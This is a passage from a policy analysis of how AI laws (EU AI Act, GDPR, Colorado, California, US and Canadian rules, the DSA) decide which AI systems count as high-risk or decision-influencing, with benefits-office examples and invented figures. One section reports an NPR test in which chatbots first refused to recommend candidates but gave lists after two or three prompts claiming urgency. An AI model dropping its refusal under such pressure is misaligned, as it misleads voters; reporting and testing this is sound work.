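A provider could try to avoid the rules by splitting an eligibility system into small parts. One part might sort the evidence, another copy wages from payslips into a table, and a third compare the total with the legal limit and propose a result. The first two might be exempt on their own. But the Commission would assess all three as one system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and the first two would then lose their exemptions.

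The rule also applies to agents, AI systems that take actions themselves to reach a goal. An agent that handles a claim may take dozens of steps, such as opening a file, searching a database and filling in a form. Each step looks trivial, but together the steps may decide the claim.

A procedural tool can remain exempt alongside a high-risk system if the two are separable and the tool doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. The condition about feeding outputs may be hard to meet. For example, if an office adds a program that reads only the documents its existing sorter has labelled "income", the sorter's labels help determine what that program finds. The sorter could then lose its exemption even though it hasn't changed.

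The draft is slightly inconsistent about how far this goes. One paragraph covers linked agent actions if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A later one seems to deny the exemption to any system within a complex interconnected system, with agents as the example. The first version fits the logic of the Act better. Under the second, even a duplicate detector could become high-risk merely because an agent calls it.

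The Commission also leaves open who should notice the connection. If the office buys the three parts from different companies, each company may be unaware of the other two parts. Only the office sees the combined system, and it may have become that system's provider by assembling the parts for its own use.

### General-purpose products

A general-purpose chatbot can write poems, but it can also be put to high-risk uses such as assessing benefit claims. If the provider markets it broadly, the Commission treats high-risk uses as intended unless the provider consistently excludes them. The exclusion has to be clear and concrete in all the provider's materials, from the instructions to the advertising.

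Capability matters here too, because the European Commission says this rule applies in particular where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". The maker of a program that only transcribes speech hardly needs to rule out its use for decisions on benefits, because the program can't make them. But a company that makes a broad assistant has to anticipate many more uses, and each improvement may add to them.

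The high-risk list uses capability differently from the thresholds for models. Training compute doesn't affect the classification, so a product built on the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section gets the same treatment as one built on the 405-billion-parameter model. A provider can also avoid the high-risk classification by properly excluding the relevant uses, but promising that nobody will misuse a model doesn't exempt it from the systemic-risk classification.

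The rule is in some tension with the Act's distinction between intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. If the provider has clearly ruled out a foreseeable use, that use counts as misuse and does not make the system high-risk, but it may count as intended if the provider has said nothing. The classification of a broad product may therefore depend more on how well the provider has written its documents than on what customers are likely to do.

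Legislators went further in banning the sale of AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems whose capabilities or design make such output foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. A disclaimer in the terms of service would hardly count as an adequate safeguard. For this one kind of harm, the criterion is what the system can do in practice with its safeguards in place.

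### When the declared purpose and the effect differ

The provider declares the system's purpose and has a financial reason to choose a harmless one. The rule that a provider must exclude a use consistently across all its materials limits this, because an authority can easily compare the terms of service with the brochures and sales videos.

That rule does not help when the provider is honest and the customer's practice changes. Suppose an office buys software that labels new claims "simple" or "complex" to divide them among staff. After a few months, case handlers begin to treat "complex" as a sign of dishonesty and refuse more of those claims. The label now harms people, although the provider never intended this use and the office never decided on it.

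If the office had deliberately started using the labels to decide claims, it would have changed the system's purpose and taken on the provider's duties. It is less clear whether a habit among the staff counts as such a change. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when responsibility passes from one organization to another.

The 2026 amendment makes it more important to get this right. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes the system's provider in place of the original one. The original provider must normally help by handing over technical documents, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not make this change.

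Providers therefore have an incentive to exclude high-risk uses, because doing so spares them both the high-risk duties and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. If the benefits office ignored the instructions and let its writing assistant decide claims, it would have to document and test a system it did not build, possibly without the documents needed to do so. This should discourage offices that know the rule, but if an office doesn't know it, claimants could be left with a system that nobody can check properly.

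Registration makes some of the providers' choices visible. A provider that relies on an exemption must record its reasons before release and enter the system in the EU database. The record must describe the system's purpose, name the exemption, and explain why it applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register, which the European Parliament and Council call crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National authorities can ask for the full record, and the Commission encourages buyers to check the database.

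However, the duty to register applies only to providers that accept their system has a listed purpose and then claim an exemption. A provider that decides its product has no listed purpose doesn't have to register it as exempt. The software that labels claims "simple" or "complex" could therefore be missing from the database, and an authority would have to learn about it from a complaint or an inspection.

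Authorities can re-examine a provider's classification, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified a system to get around the rules. The amendment may make this work harder by dividing it. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company, with exceptions for some sectors. National authorities continue to supervise most customers, including public offices. Checking whether a system's actual use matches its declared purpose requires comparing what the provider says with what the customer does, and the provider and customer may now have different supervisors. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

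An exemption also removes the duties that might reveal it was a mistake. Before using a high-risk system, certain deployers must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, and they must update the assessment if relevant elements of the use change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment. Of all the high-risk duties, this one comes closest to examining a system's effects on people in a particular place, but deployers of an exempted system don't have to carry it out.

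The starting date creates a further gap. Under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market by 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model, so an employer could buy recruitment software in 2029 that is exempt from the high-risk rules because the first copy went on sale in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. If the benefits office starts its automated batch before the rules apply and leaves the design unchanged, the system could decide claims for more than two and a half years after 2 December 2027 before it has to comply.

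## How much an output must influence a decision

Under the EU's high-risk list, a system's classification depends mainly on what its provider says it is for. Other laws apply according to how much the system's output contributed to an actual decision, which brings them closer to real-world effect. Such a law can treat two benefits offices that bought the same software differently if one studies every file and the other relies entirely on the software's summaries. But somebody then has to find out how the output influenced the decision, which is hard because much of the reasoning happens in a case handler's head.

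The laws differ in how much influence they require. They range from EU data protection law, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, to a Canadian federal directive, which covers systems that merely assist an official. The wordings used by California, the US federal government and Colorado fall in between.

### Five wordings, from narrowest to widest

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. European data protection authorities don't accept an employee's token approval of each result as a way around this rule. They require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision.

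The EU's Court of Justice extended the wording in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

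The judges wanted to close a gap in the GDPR's protection, which includes a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling concerned a number that predicts how someone will behave. It is less clear whether a written summary could also count as a decision, since a summary normally leaves the reader more to decide.

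California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means a business uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

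These conditions make the rule cover more decisions than it first appears to. If a case handler refuses a claim after reading only the summary, the decision legally counts as having no human involvement, because the handler analysed no other information. Businesses covered by the rules must notify people beforehand and explain the decision on request. With some exceptions, they must also let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer.

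Under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, a US federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety or access to public services. The output need not be the only principal basis, and a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

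The memo also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and decisions on federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption by determining that a use does not meet the definition. If a tool only sorts benefit applications by postcode, the agency could argue that the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the tool before using it, assess and monitor its impact, train its operators and give the people affected a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these duties.

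A presumption forces an agency to justify leaving out a listed use, but the agency still decides whether its own justification is good enough, so two agencies can label similar tools differently. In the 2025 inventories of AI uses, agencies could label a use as high-impact, not high-impact, or presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The last label at least lets readers see where an agency has rebutted the presumption. But if an agency never noticed that a use was on the list, the entry looks the same as one for a harmless tool.

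Colorado's law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers an output that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects its outcome. The exclusions and draft rules that go with this phrase matter as much as the phrase itself and are discussed later in this section.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or assist officials in making them. Its scope can be this broad because the duties vary with a system's impact. An agency fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement, while at the two upper levels a person must make the final decision. The directive therefore covers a tool that barely assists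 a decision, but may require little of the agency that uses it.

### The benefits office under the five wordings

The table applies each wording to the benefits office's four uses of its model, as if all these laws covered the office. But M-25-21 and the Canadian directive bind only federal bodies. California's rules bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and don't list public benefits among the decisions they cover.

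| Wording | Rule search | One-page summary of a file | Draft of a refusal letter | Automated batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated (GDPR) | No | No, if the case handler really decides | No | Yes |
| Substantially replace (California) | No | Only if the case handler relies on it alone | No | Yes |
| Principal basis (M-25-21) | Unlikely | Yes, if the decision rests mainly on it | No | Yes |
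| Materially influence (Colorado) | Unlikely | Unclear, because two exclusions conflict | No | Yes |
| Make or assist (Canada) | Possibly | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

All five wordings cover the automated batch, but none clearly covers the letter, because the case handler has already decided to refuse the claim when she asks for a draft. If the model wrote the letter before she decided, she might accept the refusal it proposed, and several of the answers would change.

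The choice of wording matters most for summaries, where the order from narrow to wide does not fully hold. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is "significantly lower" than California's, which is true for scores and recommendations. But Colorado exempts tools that only summarize, and California's test of human involvement has no obvious counterpart to that exemption. If a case handler reads only the summary, California's narrower wording could cover a tool that Colorado's wider wording leaves out.

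### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a system only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it to meet this test. The article calls "materially influence" a higher bar because the output must actually affect the outcome.

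The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the main duties that legislators dropped. Companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments, adopt a risk management policy or report risks of discrimination to the attorney general.

The remaining duties mostly concern information and review. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must tell people that it uses the technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse decision, the deployer has thirty days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have someone reconsider the case, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and may not default to the system's output.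 Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must normally give an offender sixty days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible.

Colorado's law applies to "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Its duties apply only if the output materially influences a consequential decision in one of seven domains, including work, housing, credit and public benefits. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado, unlike California, sets no minimum size for the organizations it covers.

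The law is less certain to cover the benefits office itself. Public benefits are on the list, but the law defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and a state agency may not count as one. A private contractor that assesses claims for the state would fit the definition more easily.

### The two parts of "materially influence"

An output materially influences a decision if it meets both parts of a definition:

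1. It is a factor in the decision and is more than *de minimis*, a legal term for something too small to matter.
2. It affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim, and the case handler gives the recommendation some weight. But the claimant earned too little to qualify under a fixed rule, so the claim would have failed anyway. On a strict reading, the output had no material influence because it didn't change the result. A looser reading is possible, because the law's examples of affecting an outcome include "meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision, which a recommendation could do without changing the result.

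An output can also change the result without being a factor that anyone used. When the British letter scanner misses a letter from a vulnerable person, for example, it would be odd to call the missing entry a factor in the staff's decision. The definition's factor requirement fits recommendations much better than omissions.

Several exclusions narrow the law further. One covers advertising, content moderation and "search", and could exempt the office's rule search. That tool may fall outside the law anyway if the case handler asks only about the rule and enters no personal data. Another exclusion fits the refusal letter, because it covers communicating decisions as long as the communication doesn't materially influence eligibility.

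Another exclusion covers activities related to fraud prevention technologies. Legislators may have been thinking of identity checks, which they give as an example. But read broadly, it would also exempt a model like the one behind Michigan's false fraud accusations.

### One summary, two exclusions

Two of Colorado's exclusions deal with summaries, and the same summary can be excluded under one but not the other. Suppose the benefits office's model summarizes a claimant's file and writes that she "appears to have left her job voluntarily". In an unemployment claim, that inference may determine the outcome.

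The law's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A model that only summarizes files therefore falls outside the definition. The claimant has no right to a notice, an explanation or a review under this law, however much a sentence in its summary influenced the case handler.

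The other exclusion, in the definition of a consequential decision, covers using the technology to summarize, organize or present information, but only if the system produces no recommendation, classification "or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The sentence about leaving voluntarily is an inference, and the case handler may well have relied on it. So this exclusion doesn't apply, and the claimant may be entitled to all three.

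A summary that only states where to find the employer's letter and the claimant's reply would be exempt either way. The conflict arises when a summary draws a conclusion.

If the tests are applied in order, the exclusion for tools prevails, because an excluded tool isn't automated decision-making technology and the other test is never applied to it. But the condition about inferences would then have very little effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make a provision pointless. A court could give the condition more effect by stressing the word "solely", so that a tool that characterizes the claimant counts as doing more than summarizing. It could also stress the words "used by an individual", so that the exclusion covers a tool that a case handler asks for a summary but not software that automatically adds one to every file.

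The enacted text refers to human review "of administrative processing", while Mayer Brown's summary has "or administrative processing". This one-letter difference may matter because, with "or", the exclusion could also cover a summary that goes into further processing without anyone reviewing it.

The attorney general's first draft rules, published in August in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), repeat the exclusion for tools and state that those tools' output can't materially influence a decision. The rules define "other inference" broadly, as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", but don't explain whether a tool that produces such a conclusion still counts as one that solely summarizes.

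### The draft rules

The law allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The August notice offered two versions, which differ in what counts as de minimis.

Under what the department called Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental. It doesn't become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may fail to be substantial if independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

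If a case handler bases a refusal mostly on the employer's statement and to a smaller degree on the model's recommendation, the recommendation counts under Standard 1 but may not count under Standard 2. Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of de minimis. Standard 2 excludes factors that are more than trivial but less than substantial, an exclusion that is hard to derive from the law's wording. It also revives the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 law, with a more demanding meaning.

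Both versions contain the same presumption. The department would presume material influence if the output is of a certain kind, such as a score, a recommendation or an inference, and meets three conditions:

- it pertains to the individual concerned
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or someone used it to screen the data that the decision-maker saw
- it is consistent with the outcome

The wording on screening data partly covers omissions. If a tool classifies some documents as irrelevant and hides them from the case handler, the presumption could apply even though she never looked at the classification.

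The versions also differ in how a deployer can rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, the deployer can show that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a fixed criterion such as a minimum grade average. Most of this evidence is directly relevant to whether the output could have changed the result.

Under Standard 2, the deployer can show that the decision-maker had the authority and expertise to decide, independently analysed other substantial information, and reached an outcome consistent with that information. This standard is close to California's test of human involvement and measures the quality of the process more than the influence of the output.

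Suppose a file contains good evidence on both sides. An experienced case handler reads all of it and leans slightly towards approval, but refuses after seeing that the model recommends refusal. The office could probably rebut the presumption under Standard 2 even though the model changed the outcome, because she analysed substantial information, had the authority to decide either way, and made a decision consistent with much of the evidence. A recommendation is most likely to change the outcome in close cases like this one, where almost any decision is consistent with the evidence.

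The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October and kept the presumption, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The interim draft also accepts hard cut-offs as grounds for rebutting the presumption if the deployer applies them consistently. In August, a similar provision appeared only under Standard 1.

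### Objections from business and consumer groups

Lenders had pushed for this outcome. The trade association AFSA (2026) argued that Standard 1 would make nearly every model output in a credit decision material, even where independent factors had decided the case. It preferred Standard 2 but objected that the grounds for rebuttal assumed a human reviewer, whereas in high-volume lending the independent factor is often a documented rule. The October provision on cut-offs appears to meet at least part of this objection.

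The Chamber supports Standard 2 and wants the department to drop the condition that an output be consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argues that this condition "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool triggers the presumption, so the more accurate the tool is, the more often its user has a presumption to rebut. He adds that this weakens the incentive to have a person review cases.

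The argument about causation is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but a presumption only decides who has to produce evidence. The deployer is much better placed to produce it than a refused applicant, who can't know what the reviewer read or in which order. An office whose staff record a provisional decision before they see the output would have strong evidence. Crenshaw's point about incentives is weaker. Deployers can rebut the presumption by showing independent review, so the draft gives them a reason to carry it out properly.

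The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) wanted the rules to recognize that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. This is plausible if reviewers look at each case afresh, but less so if they know why the software picked the case and treat the selection as a warning, like the case handlers in an earlier example who came to distrust claims labeled "complex".

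By contrast, the privacy organization EPIC (2026) and two partner groups asked the department in July to use the rules to close loopholes in the law itself. At the hearing on 26 October, an EPIC lawyer testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", as EPIC reported two days later. Standard 2 partly supports this worry, because an office can satisfy much of it by documenting a good review process without showing that the tool made no difference to the decision.

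Business groups at the same hearing also complained about the short implementation period and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The department has offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

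The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Rules on material influence are optional. His office had apparently not published final rules on either subject by early December. Without rules on material influence, deployers would have only the two-part definition, and the attorney general, through enforcement decisions, and the courts would have to resolve the conflict between the exclusions.

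### Measuring influence

Deployers in Colorado need some idea of a tool's influence even once they know the law covers them, because the notice after an adverse decision must describe the tool's role. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer telling a rejected applicant that it weighted an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores.

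When two scores have equal weight in a hiring decision, one can still influence the result more. Suppose the interviewers give every applicant between 70 and 75 points, while the software gives between 40 and 95. The interviewers' scores can separate two applicants by at most five points, while the software's can separate them by up to 55. The software then largely determines who gets the job, even though it is accurate to tell applicants that the two scores count equally.

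The share of decisions changed is a more direct measure of influence. The following numbers are invented. A benefits office has 1,000 files and somehow knows how its case handlers would decide each one with and without a summary:

| | Refused with summary | Approved with summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused without summary** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Approved without summary** | 80 | 720 | 800 |
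| **Total** | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Refusals rise from 200 to 260, a net shift of 6 percentage points. But the summary adds 80 refusals and removes 20, so it changes 100 decisions:

- share of decisions changed: (80 + 20) / 1,000 = 10%
- net shift in refusals: (80 − 20) / 1,000 = 6 percentage points

At the rates in the table, an office that handles 200,000 files a year would record 12,000 additional refusals, but the summaries would have changed 20,000 decisions.

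A real office has to estimate these numbers. The obvious method is a randomized trial that gives case handlers summaries for a random half of the files. The trial would reliably show whether summaries change the refusal rate, but not how many decisions they change. With a refusal rate of about 20% without summaries and 26% with them, the share of changed decisions could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. It is 6% if the summaries only add refusals, and 46% if everyone who would be refused without a summary would not be refused with one.

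To narrow this range, the office needs two decisions on the same file, for example one by a case handler who has the summary and one by a colleague who doesn't. But colleagues sometimes disagree even when neither has a summary, so the tool would not cause all of the differences. The office can measure how often this happens by giving another set of files to two case handlers who both work without summaries.

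The same person could also decide twice, first after reading the whole file and again after seeing the summary. This removes the differences between colleagues, but people tend to stick to a decision they have already made, so it probably understates the summary's influence. The test is also unrealistic, because the office bought the summariser so that case handlers wouldn't have to read eighty pages. The summary probably has the most influence when they haven't read the file.

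The office can reduce the work by testing a random sample of files. If 10% of decisions change in a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about two percentage points. With 100 files it is about six points, which is still small enough to distinguish a summariser that changes one decision in ten from one that changes almost none.

None of the five wordings specifies a percentage at which influence begins, and a percentage would not show whether the tool does harm. Some of the 80 additional refusals may be correct, because the summary mentioned a document that a tired case handler would have overlooked. To find out, the office would need experts to review the changed decisions.

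To test Colorado's presumption on the same invented numbers, suppose each summary includes a recommendation on whether to refuse the claim, and the final decision matches it in 900 of the 1,000 files. The presumption would apply to all 900, although the summaries changed at most 100 decisions. This supports Crenshaw's objection that the presumption covers many cases where the tool made no difference.

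But the duties after a decision protect people who have received an adverse one, and 80 of the 260 people refused with the summary (31%) would have received the benefit without it. If the law required each person to prove that the summary had more likely than not changed her result, these figures alone would not be enough, because the probability is only 31% for each of them. Without other evidence, all 80 would lose, and the office would not have to explain the summary's role in any refusal.

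## Search assistants: finding information for people who decide

A search assistant finds information for a person, who then decides what to do with it. The benefits office's rule search works this way. It doesn't recommend a decision on any claim, so most of the laws discussed so far probably don't cover it. But a case handler who applies the wrong rule can refuse a valid claim even though no software suggested a refusal.

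### From question to consequence

Suppose a case handler asks whether someone who quit a job to care for a sick parent can get unemployment benefit. The office's handbook excludes people who quit, but a circular from last spring makes an exception for carers.

The tool can find the circular only if somebody has added it to the collection. Even then, it may miss the circular, for example because the text says "dependent relatives" rather than "parents". If the tool finds both documents, it may rank the handbook first, and the case handler may stop reading there. The wording of an accurate answer can also mislead, since a busy reader may take "People who quit are generally not eligible" as a no.

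A link to the handbook lets the case handler check that the general rule exists, but it doesn't help her notice a missing exception. An experienced case handler may remember the circular, but a new colleague will probably refuse the claim, and the claimant may not appeal if she doesn't know about the exception either. The same can happen to every carer who claims until someone adds the circular.

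### Where the EU draft draws the line

The European Commission's draft guidelines discuss search in most detail for courts. The high-risk list includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission gives these examples:

| Tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search of case law by keyword or area of law | Not on the list | It retrieves sources without interpreting them |
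| Search of the evidence in a case, with a timeline of events | Not on the list | It organizes material without evaluating it |
| Public case-law database with ordinary-language search and summaries of decisions | On the list but exempt | It performs only narrow procedural tasks |
| Tool that reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk | It assists in the core work of judging |

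The difference among the four rows comes from who works out which sources matter. The number of steps before the consequence doesn't explain it, because the judge decides the case in every row. A judge who searches for "maintenance" and "relocation" has already decided that the case may depend on relocation, and she can try other words if the results seem inadequate. If a tool reads the facts and returns three precedents, it has made that selection for her, and she may never learn that a fourth pointed the other way. The tool can be high-risk under the draft without recommending a judgment.

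This line is hard to apply to a database that accepts questions in ordinary language. A judge could paste a page of facts into the search box and get the decisions that most resemble her case, which is close to what the high-risk tool does. The Commission would probably answer that the provider's intended purpose determines the classification, because under the draft the circumstances of use are not decisive. Two products built on the same model could then give the same judge the same list, and only the one sold as a precedent finder would be high-risk.

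The draft allows the exempt database to summarize published decisions and search results, but elsewhere it gives "identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text" as an example of going beyond retrieval. One way to reconcile the two passages is to let the database summarize a decision without explaining its implications for the case at hand.

The entry also depends on who uses the tool. The list omits tools for the parties' lawyers, although a lawyer who misses a precedent may lose her client's case. It also omits chatbots on court websites that tell visitors about deadlines and remedies, even though a visitor who gets the wrong deadline may lose the right to appeal.

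A benefits office that decides claims is normally an administrative body, so the entry on courts doesn't apply to it. The tool it uses to search rules could fall under the entry on benefits, but may be exempt as preparatory if it supplies only general legal references. A tool that also read each claimant's file and picked out the relevant rules would probably not be exempt.

### Public assistants and elections

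When someone asks a public chatbot how to register to vote, she acts on the answer herself, and no official decides anything afterwards. The EU's high-risk list does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The Commission would include voter advice applications, which ask users about their political views and present the party or candidate that matches best.

A chatbot that gives only neutral information about how, when and where to vote is not high-risk under the draft. Neither is a general-purpose chatbot with sufficient safeguards, such as a clear refusal to give voting advice. The draft classifies a system by what it is for and calls its actual result "immaterial", so a chatbot would not become high-risk by giving someone a wrong deadline that keeps them from voting.

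A chatbot that at first refuses to recommend political candidates may do so after a few more prompts. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates before the November midterms. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's test, which used three invented New York voters and five chatbots. All five chatbots declined at first. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter. None gave a list to the independent voter.

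OpenAI objected that the test deliberately tried to elicit such answers and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often ChatGPT gives such answers. But if a provider avoids the high-risk class because its chatbot refuses to give voting advice, an authority will need to know whether the chatbot still refuses when asked again.

### Reach as a third criterion

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), regulates online services such as search engines and social networks. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.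 Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold.

This criterion measures reach, the number of people a service affects or could affect. It differs from capability because a mediocre assistant with 50 million users would meet the threshold, while the world's best model with one million would not. It also differs from directness because nobody has to show that any answer changed what a user did.

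The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with additional duties for ChatGPT. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that independent auditors must check its compliance and that approved researchers can request data to study these risks.

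It is not fully clear which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT can also answer without searching. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) interprets the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational function. She notes that the platform label would have come with a safe harbour, a protection from liability.

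Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment might still cover the conversational part, because OpenAI must also examine "related systems". When a voter asks ChatGPT about a deadline, the DSA's duties clearly apply if it searches the web, but they may not if it answers from what it learned in training, even though that answer is more likely to be out of date.

A user threshold is much easier to check than a tool's influence on decisions, but it also has gaps. The 45 million figure is for the whole EU, so an assistant that every adult in Estonia used before a national election would have roughly a million users and stay far below it. Each service is also counted separately, so a company could supply the same search tool to a hundred apps with a million users each without any of the apps reaching the threshold.

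### How often the answers are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Thirty core questions came from what audiences had asked. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

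At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included links that did not support the claim and answers without any source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers.

An answer can be correct and still cite the wrong page, so the 45% figure doesn't mean that nearly half of all users would have come away with a false belief. The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people don't ask for that, and it may have made good sourcing harder. The raters worked for broadcasters that compete with these assistants for an audience. Still, bad links weaken the argument that users can always check an answer for themselves.

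The answers date from May and June 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's models. The assistants were already improving by then. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Refusals also fell, from 3% to 0.5% across all the questions in the later test. Results varied widely by topic. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those on the changing death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

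Voting rules also change, and they differ from state to state. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents the test of seven AI services that NPR reported on. Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test. Researchers asked the services common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions about 63 close races, collecting more than 150,000 answers by late October.

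In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three answers from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had compared the two versions and found similar results.

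Other tests of election answers produced very different numbers:

- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found 29% of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% potentially misleading in a meaningful way.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error.
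- Across all of its questions, and not only those about how to vote, Gardner's study found a clear factual error in just 5.1% of answers.

The tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't give a single error rate for chatbots. ISD and Gardner both counted mistakes that could mislead a voter separately, and in each case these made up about two fifths of the flawed answers. An authority that wants to know about effects should look at the number of these potentially misleading answers rather than the total number of flawed ones.

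Some users can also get worse answers than an average suggests. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A voter who gets a refusal may find better information on the official website, or may give up.

### What people do with the answers

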